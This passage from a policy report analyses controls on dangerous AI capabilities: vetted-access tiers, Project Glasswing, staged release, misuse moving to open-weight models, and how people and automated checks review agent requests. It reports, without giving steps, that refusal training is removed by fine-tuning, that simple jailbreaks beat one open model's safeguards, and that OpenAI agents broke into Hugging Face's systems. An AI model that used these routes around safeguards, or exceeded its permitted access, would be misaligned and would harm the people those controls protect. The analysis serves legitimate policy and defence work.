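By late 2026 both companies had tiered programmes for security professionals. The table draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's description of its programme, Daybreak. Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.

| Tier | Who can apply | What they must show | What they can then do |
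|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID or business registration, the nature of their security work, secure logins | Analyse malware, respond to attacks, check whether flaws are real |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | The above, plus evidence of testing experience, background checks on staff and tighter control of devices | Do penetration testing and write exploits |
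| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authority to test critical systems, in a review that involves the US government | Test systems such as power grids and payments between banks |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Identity and intended use; individuals also need a physical security key | Do defensive work with fewer refusals from some general models |
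| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Stronger verification and separate approval | Use models trained for hacking, and get fewer refusals from general ones |

A user's tier can greatly affect how much help they get. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of advanced hacking requests, such as bypassing a login. OpenAI's general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue users. The specialised model that Red users get completed 95%. A Blue user's identity check therefore unlocks almost none of the most dangerous help, although it may remove many refusals in everyday defensive work. Only Red users get fewer refusals on OpenAI's newest general models, including GPT-6.2 Astra.

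Approved users remain under supervision. Anthropic normally requires them to let it keep their data so it can monitor for misuse, though some organisations are exempt. Its ban on extortion, mass destruction of data and requests with a stated malicious purpose applies in every tier, and its biology safeguards stay in place. By default, users may work only on their own organisation's systems or take part in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. OpenAI forbids customers from reselling access or testing systems without permission.

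In biology, OpenAI deals mainly with institutions. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that the company offered GPT-Rosalind to selected enterprise customers in April. According to OpenAI's *Request access*, an institution must be doing research with a clear public benefit, limit access to staff who need it and put a named person in charge of safety. The person who applies must also pass a government ID check. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* describes a related scheme in which OpenAI pays for access for selected governments and for developers working on vaccines, diagnostics and early warning of epidemics.

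OpenAI has a separate programme that gives biologists fuller use of its general models. The terms in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* require the customer to have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff and someone who watches for it. The customer must also tell OpenAI about suspected misuse within 24 hours, and pay the costs if outsiders bring claims over a breach of the terms by anyone using its access. Here a supplier's control leads users to adopt controls of their own instead of crowding them out. A university that might never have assigned anyone to watch for AI misuse has to do so to get this access.

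Suppliers can also give people the benefits of a dangerous model without letting them use it directly. In August Anthropic began running its Mythos 5 model inside a tool that scans a customer's code, lists flaws and suggests repairs, but the customer can't ask it for an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is much lower when users receive only specific outputs. This approach suits a small hospital that needs its software repaired and has no security team that could qualify for a higher tier, but not a penetration tester, whose job is to attempt the attack.

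### What defenders did with early access

Developers can also use credentials to decide when someone gets a model. In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, a restricted release of Mythos Preview that gave companies such as Microsoft, Google and Cisco time to search their own software for vulnerabilities before outsiders had anything comparable. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within about a month, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with a weaker Claude model.

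Repairs to open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, went more slowly. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model found 6,202 flaws that it rated severe. Security experts checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 91% were real and 62% were severe. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 530 severe flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Many of the reports were recent, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

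Critics found these reports hard to check. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic had already pointed out that publishing unpatched flaws would help attackers. But months later, the security firm VulnCheck found that Anthropic's public ledger didn't add up to the 421 fixes the company claimed, and suspected that nobody had reviewed it properly.

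Public vulnerability records provide more independent evidence. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 Glasswing firms with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms exclude, over the six months before and after the launch. Relative to the Chinese firms, the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120%, or 36 extra vulnerabilities per firm each month. Their disclosures of high-impact flaws rose even more. The number of flaws that the firms' own teams found and published rose from about 4 per firm each month to 32.

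Mosk also checked whether repairs had slowed. Among flaws reported through one large independent programme, Glasswing firms took no longer to issue fixes, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. This covers only flaws the firms had fixed and disclosed, so there could still be a backlog of others. The records also can't show whether users installed the fixes.

The comparison with Chinese firms isn't ideal, because they are mostly smaller and follow different disclosure rules. Compared with 26 large firms from other countries, the increase was about 40%, though that estimate is less certain. That comparison ends in May, before Anthropic expanded the programme to some 150 more organisations in over 15 countries and before most of the increase had appeared. The effect is probably substantial, but its estimated size depends a good deal on the comparison used.

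It is less clear that the head start prevented attacks. The share of Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds relative to Chinese firms, but Mosk finds no change in the number exploited. A rise in disclosures to 2.2 times their former level would by itself cut the share by 55%. The result is still reassuring, because publishing a flaw can help attackers, and the extra disclosures don't seem to have done so. The repairs' effect on attacks may also show up only later.

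The programme also affected independent researchers, who had no access to Mythos Preview and now competed with companies that did. Those who had previously worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many elsewhere. The firms' AI-assisted searching thus crowded out some of these researchers' work, but they turned to software that had received less attention. But newcomers reported more flaws in Glasswing firms' products, so outside reports about those products rose overall.

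Experts disagree about how long such a head start lasts. American Banker's *Experts throw cold water on Anthropic's new AI model* reports that the security firm Aisle gave small open-weight models the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had showcased, and that the models "recovered much of the same analysis". But analysing a flaw that someone has already picked out is easier than finding it among millions of lines of code. On a test of writing exploits that Mosk cites, Mythos Preview scored 57, compared with 41 for OpenAI's best public model and 21 for a leading Chinese one. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that the best Chinese models were four to seven months behind American ones on hacking tasks. That suggests a head start of months, which is enough for a company with a large security team but perhaps too short for volunteers.

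### Gans's model of a bank and an attacker

A longer head start gives defenders more time but makes everyone else wait longer for a useful model. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) analyses this choice together with liability. In its model, a bank and an attacker search the bank's software for unknown vulnerabilities. The bank repairs the ones it finds, while the attacker needs only one to break in. Policy sets the length of a defensive window, during which the attacker has to wait, and the bank's liability for a breach. The window gives the bank time to make repairs, and liability affects how hard it works at them.

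Gans finds that making the bank liable for only part of the harm from a breach can be best, even when the bank has some head start. This is because full liability makes the bank count all the harm, but an attacker who expects it to repair its flaws soon has a reason to hurry and find one first. Suppose a breach costs $100 million, and raising the bank's liability from half of this to all of it makes the bank spend $8 million more on defence. If the attacker didn't react, the chance of a breach would fall from 20% to 10%, which is worth $10 million. If he hurries and the chance falls only to 14%, the extra defence is worth $6 million, less than it costs, so it would have been better to leave liability at half.

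During the window, however, the attacker can't respond by attacking sooner, so more of the bank's extra effort goes into lowering the risk. Gans finds that a longer window therefore calls for "weakly higher" liability, meaning that the best level rises or stays the same. In his main case, where the bank's initial exposure is low, full liability is best once the window is long enough. The two policies are complements in the model because stronger liability is worth more when the bank has time to act on it.

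The best length of the window depends on what the delay costs everyone else. Suppose that releasing a model at once would cause $50 million in expected losses, and that each week of exclusive access lets the bank remove a fifth of the losses that remain. Ignoring the attacker's reaction, the first week saves $10 million, the second $8 million, the sixth $3.3 million and the seventh $2.6 million. If each week's delay costs other users $3 million, the best window is six weeks. If it costs them more than $10 million, immediate release is best. Gans similarly finds that when wide availability is more valuable, a shorter window and weaker liability can both be justified. His analysis also includes the option of withholding a model altogether, which makes sense if the harm from release would outweigh the benefits however well the bank prepared.

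Better AI doesn't necessarily call for longer windows. If the bank in this example could remove two-fifths of the remaining losses each week, it would save $20 million in the first week, so a head start would be worthwhile even if delay cost up to $20 million a week. But if delay cost $3 million a week, the best window would shrink from six weeks to four, because the bank would finish the valuable repairs sooner. Gans similarly concludes that improvements that help both sides search make staged access the best choice in more cases, but need not lengthen the window.

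In Gans's model, the bank repairs what it finds, but under Glasswing, open-source maintainers had more reports than they could handle. A longer window does little for defenders who lack the capacity to use it. Liability wouldn't help much either, since most volunteers couldn't pay damages and might stop maintaining the software. Money and staff would help them more. In August Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for securing open-source projects, but credits pay for AI use, and maintainers mainly lack human time.

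### Privacy and borrowed accounts

A credential system links users' real names to their sensitive questions. The supplier's records of a security team's work may also describe unrepaired holes in the team's own systems, so the records would be valuable to a thief. Wybitul recommends clear privacy policies and monitoring that reveals as little as possible about individuals. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data on infrastructure they control, but this wasn't generally available when it described the plan. The privacy objection is weaker for the few people who want exploits or advanced virology, who often already work under supervision. It would become much more serious if suppliers extended identity checks to ordinary conversations.

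Credentials also identify a user but are only a rough guide to what that user intends. Someone can steal a verified researcher's account, or the researcher can lend it to a friend or misuse it. Soon after Glasswing began, Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating. The danger is greater at higher tiers, since a stolen Daybreak Red account is far more useful to a hacker than an ordinary one.

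The companies have responded mostly by making accounts harder to steal. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to have a physical key whose login secret can't be copied to another device. Anthropic limits the number of users in its upper tiers, and from December 15, 2026 it will no longer let Defense Access customers use long-lived software keys, which are easy to pass on. These measures do little about a trusted employee who turns malicious. The supplier depends on monitoring and on the customer's supervision for that, so verifying a user is a poor reason to stop monitoring the account.

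### Who gets left out, and who decides

Small and foreign defenders find it harder to qualify. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access, but it needs a year-old business registration, two testers with professional certificates and evidence of recent work. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. The first participants OpenAI named in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) were mostly large American banks and technology companies. However, it also committed $10 million in credits, partly for teams with fewer resources.

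Starting with large companies is well justified because a repair by Microsoft or Apple protects everyone who uses their products, including people in countries where the model isn't available. But the same reasoning counts against excluding Chinese firms, whose routers and phones are also used around the world. Anthropic has to weigh this against the risk that a government would force such a firm to share its access. Its October guidance lists such compulsion as one ground for refusing an applicant, and calls for more caution with organisations that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or police.

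Suppliers make most of these judgements themselves. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies, and OpenAI's biology terms give the company similarly broad powers. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn or explain a failed identity check. The company once removed some Daybreak Blue users because of an error in its verification process, and told them to apply again with no guarantee of getting back in. An independent researcher who competes with approved firms could lose income because of such a mistake.

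A supplier's interests may also differ from the public's. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models an AI company that weighs its own profits against the welfare of the whole system when choosing how to release a model to defenders and attackers. A company that sells security tools might, for instance, be slow to approve a firm that builds competing ones. None of the programmes' published terms provides for an appeal to anyone outside the company.

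Governments have started to help decide who gets access, which doesn't necessarily make it fairer. GARP (2026), a professional association for risk managers, reports that the US commerce secretary allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 on June 26, four days before he lifted the controls on it. The US government also helps review every application for Anthropic's highest tier, so a foreign power grid operator may need approval from both Anthropic and the US government, neither of which answers to voters in the operator's country. Wybitul proposes relying on existing professional and government certificates, which would leave suppliers with less to decide. He acknowledges that some countries don't issue them, and suggests that suppliers approve researchers in those countries individually until they do.

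## Whether safeguards reduce misuse or move it to other models

Security firms and criminals who fail Anthropic's or OpenAI's checks can still download open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can copy, run and alter. Supplier-side controls work only where a supplier can restrict access, so the harm they prevent depends on what misusers do after a refusal. Supporters of safeguards expect many misusers to give up or do worse with a weaker tool. Critics expect them to switch to an unmonitored model that works nearly as well.

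### How displacement changes what a safeguard prevents

Suppose a supplier's controls block *B* attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. A share *d* of the blocked misusers move to another model, which is *q* times as effective for their purpose. The net number of successful attempts that the controls prevent is

*B*(1 − *dq*).

In the earlier fraud example, the supplier blocked 900 of 1,000 attempts. If half of those move to a model that is 40% as effective, these 450 attempts produce the equivalent of 180 successful frauds, so the controls prevent 720 frauds rather than 900. The table shows how quickly this number can fall.

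| Share of blocked attempts that move (*d*) | Alternative 40% as effective | 70% as effective | Equally effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 828 | 774 | 720 |
| 50% | 720 | 585 | 450 |
| 90% | 576 | 333 | 90 |

As open-weight models catch up, *q* rises. The share of people who move probably rises too, because a better alternative gives them more reason to switch. The result may therefore move diagonally across the table, from 828 towards 90.

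Both quantities depend on the crime. Even old open-weight models can write convincing romantic messages, so *q* is probably already close to 1 for romance scams. Breaking into a well-defended network is much harder, and the best closed models may still have a large advantage there.

Legitimate users can also move to other models. If a filter wrongly blocks a penetration tester, she can run an open-weight model on her own computer, so the filter harms her less than if she had no alternative. If legitimate users and misusers moved at the same rate and found the alternative equally useful, the filter's benefits and the harm from its false alarms would shrink by the same proportion. The filter might then prevent too little harm to justify its running costs.

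### How effective the alternatives are

Many of the recent measurements of *q* concern hacking. In July 2026, British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its weights became public. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that it scored 32.2%, while the top US models averaged 76.2%, a ratio of 0.42. This ratio is only a rough guide to *q*, because a criminal needs enough ability to attack his target and gains nothing from having more.

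Another approach is to measure how long open models take to match closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did this in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the source of the four-to-seven-month estimate above. It gave models 70 short hacking tasks and had them attack simulated company networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. On the 32-step attack, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

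The open models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and the comparable Claude model cost $15.17. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, cost 28 cents on tasks where its Claude counterpart cost $12.50. For large-scale misuse, such as probing thousands of small companies, a cheap model that often fails could be more useful than an expensive one that usually works.

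By December the alternatives were much better. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) tested Moonshot's newer model on networks with stronger defences. Mythos 5 dates from June, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights became public in November. On one network, Kimi completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. Ten attempts are too few to tell which model is better, and neither completed the hardest network. But for attacks like these, *q* relative to Mythos 5 had risen to about 1 within five months. If half of blocked hackers switch models, a safeguard on Mythos 5 that would have prevented 720 attacks when *q* was 0.4 would now prevent 450.

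Closed models have also improved since June, and AISI concludes that the gap between open and closed models has broadly held. A safeguard therefore becomes less useful as the model it protects gets older, but safeguards on the newest models still block capabilities that misusers can't get elsewhere.

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag in general capability vary. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in May that they had trailed by four months on average since January. Its later analysis, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag for hacking, even for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on an index of general capability when its weights came out, and 93 days behind by December 3. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind.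 The lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model, so estimates depend partly on how recently that last happened.

Estimates of how far open models lag also depend on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months where the questions are public, but eight to ten months where they are private. Developers may have tuned open models to do well on the public questions. If so, public scores overstate how useful these models are to a criminal, who needs them to work on unfamiliar targets. AISI's results are stronger evidence in this respect because AISI builds its own test networks.

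Running a large model privately takes resources, too. Kimi K3.1 Pro has around 3 trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer. A small-time scammer would have to rent servers or use a company that hosts the model, and either would leave records. But a misuser who manages to run a model privately has no supplier watching, which may make up for the model being somewhat less capable.

### Removing safeguards from a downloaded model

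Anyone who holds a model's weights can switch off any filter that runs alongside it and train the model further. According to AISI, this further training can often easily reverse refusal training. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that only one skilled person has to do this. That person can publish the altered model, and people without the skill to alter it themselves can download it.

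Many misusers don't need to go to this trouble. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's hacking tasks and that a successful attack cost about $42. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so it had an interest in this comparison. But AISI, which has no such interest, also found that safeguards barely slowed its tests of open-weight models.

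Closed models share some of this weakness if their supplier lets customers train them further. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of an OpenAI model through the company's customisation service, for less than 20 cents. The supplier of a closed model can respond by screening customers' training data or withdrawing the service, but the developer of an open model can do nothing about copies already downloaded.

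### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Because misusers can strip out refusals, a developer of open weights has more reason to limit what the model learns in the first place. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material related to cyberattacks from its training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

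| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts lowered the model's success rate by 9.5 percentage points, about a sixth of what it would otherwise have gained over its predecessor. This doubled its failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, which matters more to an attacker who needs several steps to succeed in a row. If the same rates applied to each of five independent steps, the chance of completing them all would fall from 61% to 35%.

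Switching between models reduces even this benefit. A hacker who finds the released Kimi too weak can use DeepSeek's model, which is only 4.8 points behind the version that Moonshot held back. For anyone willing to switch, Moonshot's cuts therefore achieve about half of what they seem to.

Moonshot said it aimed to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. It met that aim on its own test, where DeepSeek's model scores higher, but not on AISI's networks, where Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach the level of Mythos 5. Hacking may be especially hard to filter out of training data, because a model that is very good at programming can probably work out a lot about breaking programs. Dangerous biology may be easier to separate from the rest of a model's training. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted later retraining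 much better than models that developers had patched after training, without losing performance on unrelated tasks. They also caution that researchers don't yet know which training material produces which abilities.

Developers are also trying to make safety training harder to undo, but Tse and colleagues report that current safeguards typically fail against the full range of changes a user can make. A more distant possibility is to put dangerous knowledge in a separate module and leave that module out of the public release. Wybitul proposed a similar separation to limit access to users with credentials.

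### Which models misusers choose

There is much less evidence about *d*. Most of what the public knows about criminals' use of AI comes from suppliers, who report on the accounts they catch. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, points to two cases documented by Anthropic, an extortion campaign and an espionage operation, in which attackers had Claude carry out much of the hacking. These attackers chose a closed service that could ban them even though open-weight models were available, so some misusers evidently value quality or convenience over privacy. But both cases came before GLM-5.2, and Saxe expects attackers to use models they can run without any supplier seeing. OpenAI has also found that misusers increasingly combine several models, which suggests that switching isn't difficult for them.

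Suppliers' reports of banned accounts can't show how many misusers have moved to other models. A scammer who gives up after a refusal and one who downloads another model look the same to the supplier, because both stop using their accounts. If a supplier bans fewer accounts next year, its safeguards may have deterred people or sent them elsewhere. The number of bans also doesn't show a supplier's share of all misuse, because a company that looks harder will find more, and a developer of open-weight models usually has no accounts to check.

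Government figures don't show whether safeguards reduce misuse or move it to other models. The FBI's count of AI-related scams relies on complaints, and victims rarely know which model wrote the messages. Investigators who seize a criminal's computer might find out, but only for the criminals they catch. Researchers could make a better estimate if one company suddenly tightened its safeguards on a known date. They could then check whether criminal forums began to discuss other models, and whether the number of attacks fell or only their style changed.

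Evidence from related restrictions shows that displacement happens, but not how much. Gomes cites a US case in which a network smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia AI chips past export controls in about eight months. We can't tell what share of foreign demand this met without knowing how many chips foreign buyers would have bought if there were no controls. He also cites a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using banned AI tools. One disobedient employee is enough to put an organisation in that group, and most such employees are trying to get their work done, so the figure is weak evidence of how criminals behave.

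### The open-weight paradox

Gomes argues that restricting access to open-weight models can undermine safety. Most countries can't train leading models, since only 30 host public cloud centres with the necessary chips. For countries that can't, downloading an open-weight model is one of the few ways to avoid depending on foreign companies. If governments restrict these models and offer nothing in their place, Gomes expects people to turn to informal channels and to suppliers that Western rules don't cover. Nobody would then be able to audit their activity, some of which could be audited before.

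In the displacement formula, blocking can increase misuse only if the alternative model is better than the original, because *dq* would have to exceed 1. But the formula leaves out the value of monitoring. In an earlier example, penalties stopped 80% of attempted scams when the supplier kept logs and only 5% when it didn't. If a supplier kept logs but blocked nothing, 200 of 1,000 attempted scams would succeed. Suppose it also blocks 900 of them. Of the 100 that get past, 20 succeed. Half of the blocked 900 move to an unmonitored model that is 40% as effective, and 171 of those succeed. The total is 191, only 9 fewer than without blocking. If the alternative were 90% as effective, the total would be about 405, roughly double the number without blocking.

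This example probably exaggerates the danger, because many scammers would leave a service that reported them to the police once the arrests began, even if it never refused them. It also applies only to harms that a society can tolerate while it gathers evidence. No supplier should help someone make a nerve agent so that the police can identify them. For cheap and common frauds, though, there is a real case for watching some suspicious accounts before closing them.

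Gomes still thinks governments should act on open-weight models. He considers combining restrictions with monitored, subsidised cloud access, which would keep more users where somebody can audit them. He prefers to let weights circulate and build controls into chips, which would verify what they are running, under an international body comparable to the one that inspects nuclear sites. He acknowledges that the large stock of existing chips lacks such features. Small models also run on ordinary computers, so his proposal would mainly affect the largest models, and only after years of replacing hardware.

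Supporters of openness also argue that defenders can use the same models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. They disagree partly about who benefits, since Hugging Face has engineers who can adapt a new model during an attack and most hospitals don't.

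### Releasing weights in stages

Developers have several options between publishing a model's weights and keeping them secret. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose that developers open a model only as far as they can show is safe. Tse and colleagues propose three zones based on a similar idea. In the green zone, the developer fully releases the model, provided that the risk would be acceptable even if someone removed its safeguards. In the yellow zone, the developer releases the model in stages or only to approved users. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release.

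The zone depends partly on how well society can protect itself, so a model that is too dangerous to publish today might be acceptable once defences improve. It also depends on what people can already get. If an equally capable model is freely available, another adds little risk. That reasoning can mislead when many developers apply it in turn. In the fraud example, safeguards on closed models prevent 720 frauds when half of blocked misusers switch and *q* is 0.40. A new open model that raises *q* to 0.45 lowers that number by only about 23, but six such releases lower it by 135. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend as well as each release.

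In August, Z.ai, whose staff helped write this framework, staged the release of GLM-5.3, a model it had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities. The company delayed the weights by two weeks while selected security partners used the model in controlled settings, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then published them under a licence with almost no restrictions. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with OpenAI's and Anthropic's permanent registration requirements.

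Two weeks is a very short head start, given that open-source maintainers still had a large backlog several weeks into Project Glasswing. Developers have good reason to wait longer when in doubt, because they can publish a closed model later but can never withdraw an open one. But a cautious developer bears the commercial cost of waiting, and gains little safety if a rival publishes something similar in the meantime. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. Staged release is therefore another of Varian's weakest-link systems, and voluntary restraint is unlikely to sustain it for long. Governments haven't yet supplied a common rule. Mozilla, an advocate of openness, notes in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that Washington debated a ban on open models and decided against it.

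### What displacement means for outside defences

Outside defences such as DNA-order screening and a bank's fraud checks work the same way whichever model a misuser chose, so displacement makes them more valuable. If nobody switches models, the bank's control in the first fraud example stops 80% of the 100 attempts that reach it and saves $3.2 million, less than its $10 million cost. If half the blocked attempts move to a model that is 40% as effective, the equivalent of 280 attempts reach the bank, and its control saves about $9 million. If that model is 90% as effective, the equivalent of 505 attempts reach the bank and the control saves about $16 million, which makes it well worth paying for even though neither the bank nor the supplier has changed anything.

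Supplier safeguards and outside defences are still substitutes here, but weaker ones. If every blocked misuser switched to an equally good model, the supplier's efforts would make no difference to a bank. As open alternatives improve, it becomes a bigger mistake for a bank to cut its fraud team because chatbots refuse more requests.

A July 2026 article in Lawfare takes this reasoning further, arguing that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on their desk, and should shift effort from guardrails and export bans to cybersecurity. It calls keeping dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle". The article seems right that extra money should go to cybersecurity, but its case for putting less effort into guardrails seems weaker. Open models lag closed ones by several months, which gives defenders time to prepare only if the closed models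 have safeguards. Without those safeguards, attackers would get the newest capabilities on the day of release. AISI's estimates also cover only hacking, so they don't justify relaxing safeguards against biological weapons.

Defenders can use the time to fix flaws, but a fix protects nobody until it is installed. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, studied the delay between Mozilla publishing a fix for Firefox and users receiving it. Working from the published fixes, GLM-5.3 used about $1,000 worth of computing to build attacks on six recent versions of the browser, which required a victim only to load a web page. Programmes such as Glasswing produce many more fixes, and attackers can use each one to locate a flaw in software that hasn't yet been updated. Funding for finding vulnerabilities therefore does the most good alongside funding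 for shipping and installing updates quickly, especially at organisations such as hospitals, which can't change their systems in a week.

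## Whether people use safety controls, and whether safer products make them careless

Like security updates, many controls on AI systems depend on users to switch them on, read a warning or turn down an agent's request. Some critics of supplier-side controls also argue that people take less care when they believe a product is safe. If so, this would offset some of the benefit of better safeguards.

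### The controls that users hold

AI agents can run commands, open files and spend money, so many of them ask permission before they act. Users can also set standing rules, such as letting the agent read a folder without asking or forbidding it to delete anything. Employers and parents have similar controls over how employees and children use AI.

| Control | Who sets it | Misuse it can stop | How someone who means harm avoids it |
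|---|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts and spending limits on an agent | The user | Carelessness, such as letting an agent wipe a customer database | Approves the request |
| Workplace filters, access limits and logs | The employer | Staff pasting secrets into a chatbot, or running a fraud from the company's account | Uses a personal account or device |
| Parental controls | A parent | A teenager making sexual images of a classmate on the linked account | Opens another account or uses another service |

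A fraudster won't use his own permission settings to restrain himself. Employers' and parents' controls are somewhat stronger, because one person sets them and another is bound by them. An employer's controls can stop a malicious employee on the company's systems, but not on his own phone. Controls left to users therefore mainly prevent careless harm.

Parents also have to know that their child uses AI. The News International's *French parents underestimate children's AI use, survey finds* (2026) reports that 40% of French children aged 11 to 12 use general-purpose AI tools every week, while only 26% of their parents realise it. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) found that nearly half of US 9- to 12-year-olds had used an AI chatbot or companion, although the most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13. A ten-year-old who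 gives a false birth date may have an ordinary account with no parent linked to it.

Parents who do know about the controls have a fairly long list of settings. InternetUA's *Батьківський контроль у ChatGPT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of an Engadget guide, describes the ones in ChatGPT's version for teenagers. Once a parent and a teenager have linked their accounts, the parent can control image generation and block the service at certain hours, and gets an alert if the teenager discusses self-harm or harming others. By default, a filter for sensitive content is on, but no hours are blocked and the agent can access the open internet, so a parent who only links the accounts gets limited protection.

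The alerts may also be unreliable. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports a test by the non-profit Common Sense Media, whose findings OpenAI disputes. The miss rate depends on how many of the 450 prompts warranted an alert.

*I gave my kids iPads with every safety setting turned on* (Redeker, 2026) describes a simpler control that worked. When Redeker's daughter, then about seven, tried to download an AI friend app from an advertisement, the tablet sent an approval request to her mother's phone. Redeker said no and explained why. She had already found the tablets hard to supervise, and this episode made her take them away.

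*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) argues that legislators should promote parental controls and avoid age checks and blanket bans, but this evidence complicates that argument. Parental controls interfere less with legitimate use than age checks or bans, but they reach only families where a parent knows about the account and has time to manage it. Few figures exist on how many parents use them.

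### How carefully people check an agent's requests

The evidence on programmers, who have used agents longer than most people, is much better. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. That needn't mean they are careless, because most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. They also reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they do object when they have something substantial to read. But many have stopped reviewing individual actions, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission prompts switched off.

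Anthropic also tested whether people catch dangerous permission requests. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which suggests that repetition reduces attention.

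The company then ran the same commands past "auto mode", an automated check that approves safe actions and blocks risky ones. It blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%. The overlap between the two shows how much human review adds:

| | Dangerous commands stopped |
|---|---|
| Human review alone | 143 |
| Automated check alone | 937 |
| Both together | 943 |

Human review stops 143 dangerous commands by itself but only 6 more once the automated check is in place. If the two failed independently, people would have caught about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands that the check missed. They caught only 6, apparently because commands that get past the check also tend to look harmless to people. The two controls are therefore strong substitutes, more so than the independent layers in the earlier fraud example.

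Anthropic had an interest in this result because it published the study to explain why it was replacing most prompts with the automated check. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose by approving a bad command. A programmer protecting her employer's live database would probably read commands more carefully, though perhaps not six times as carefully.

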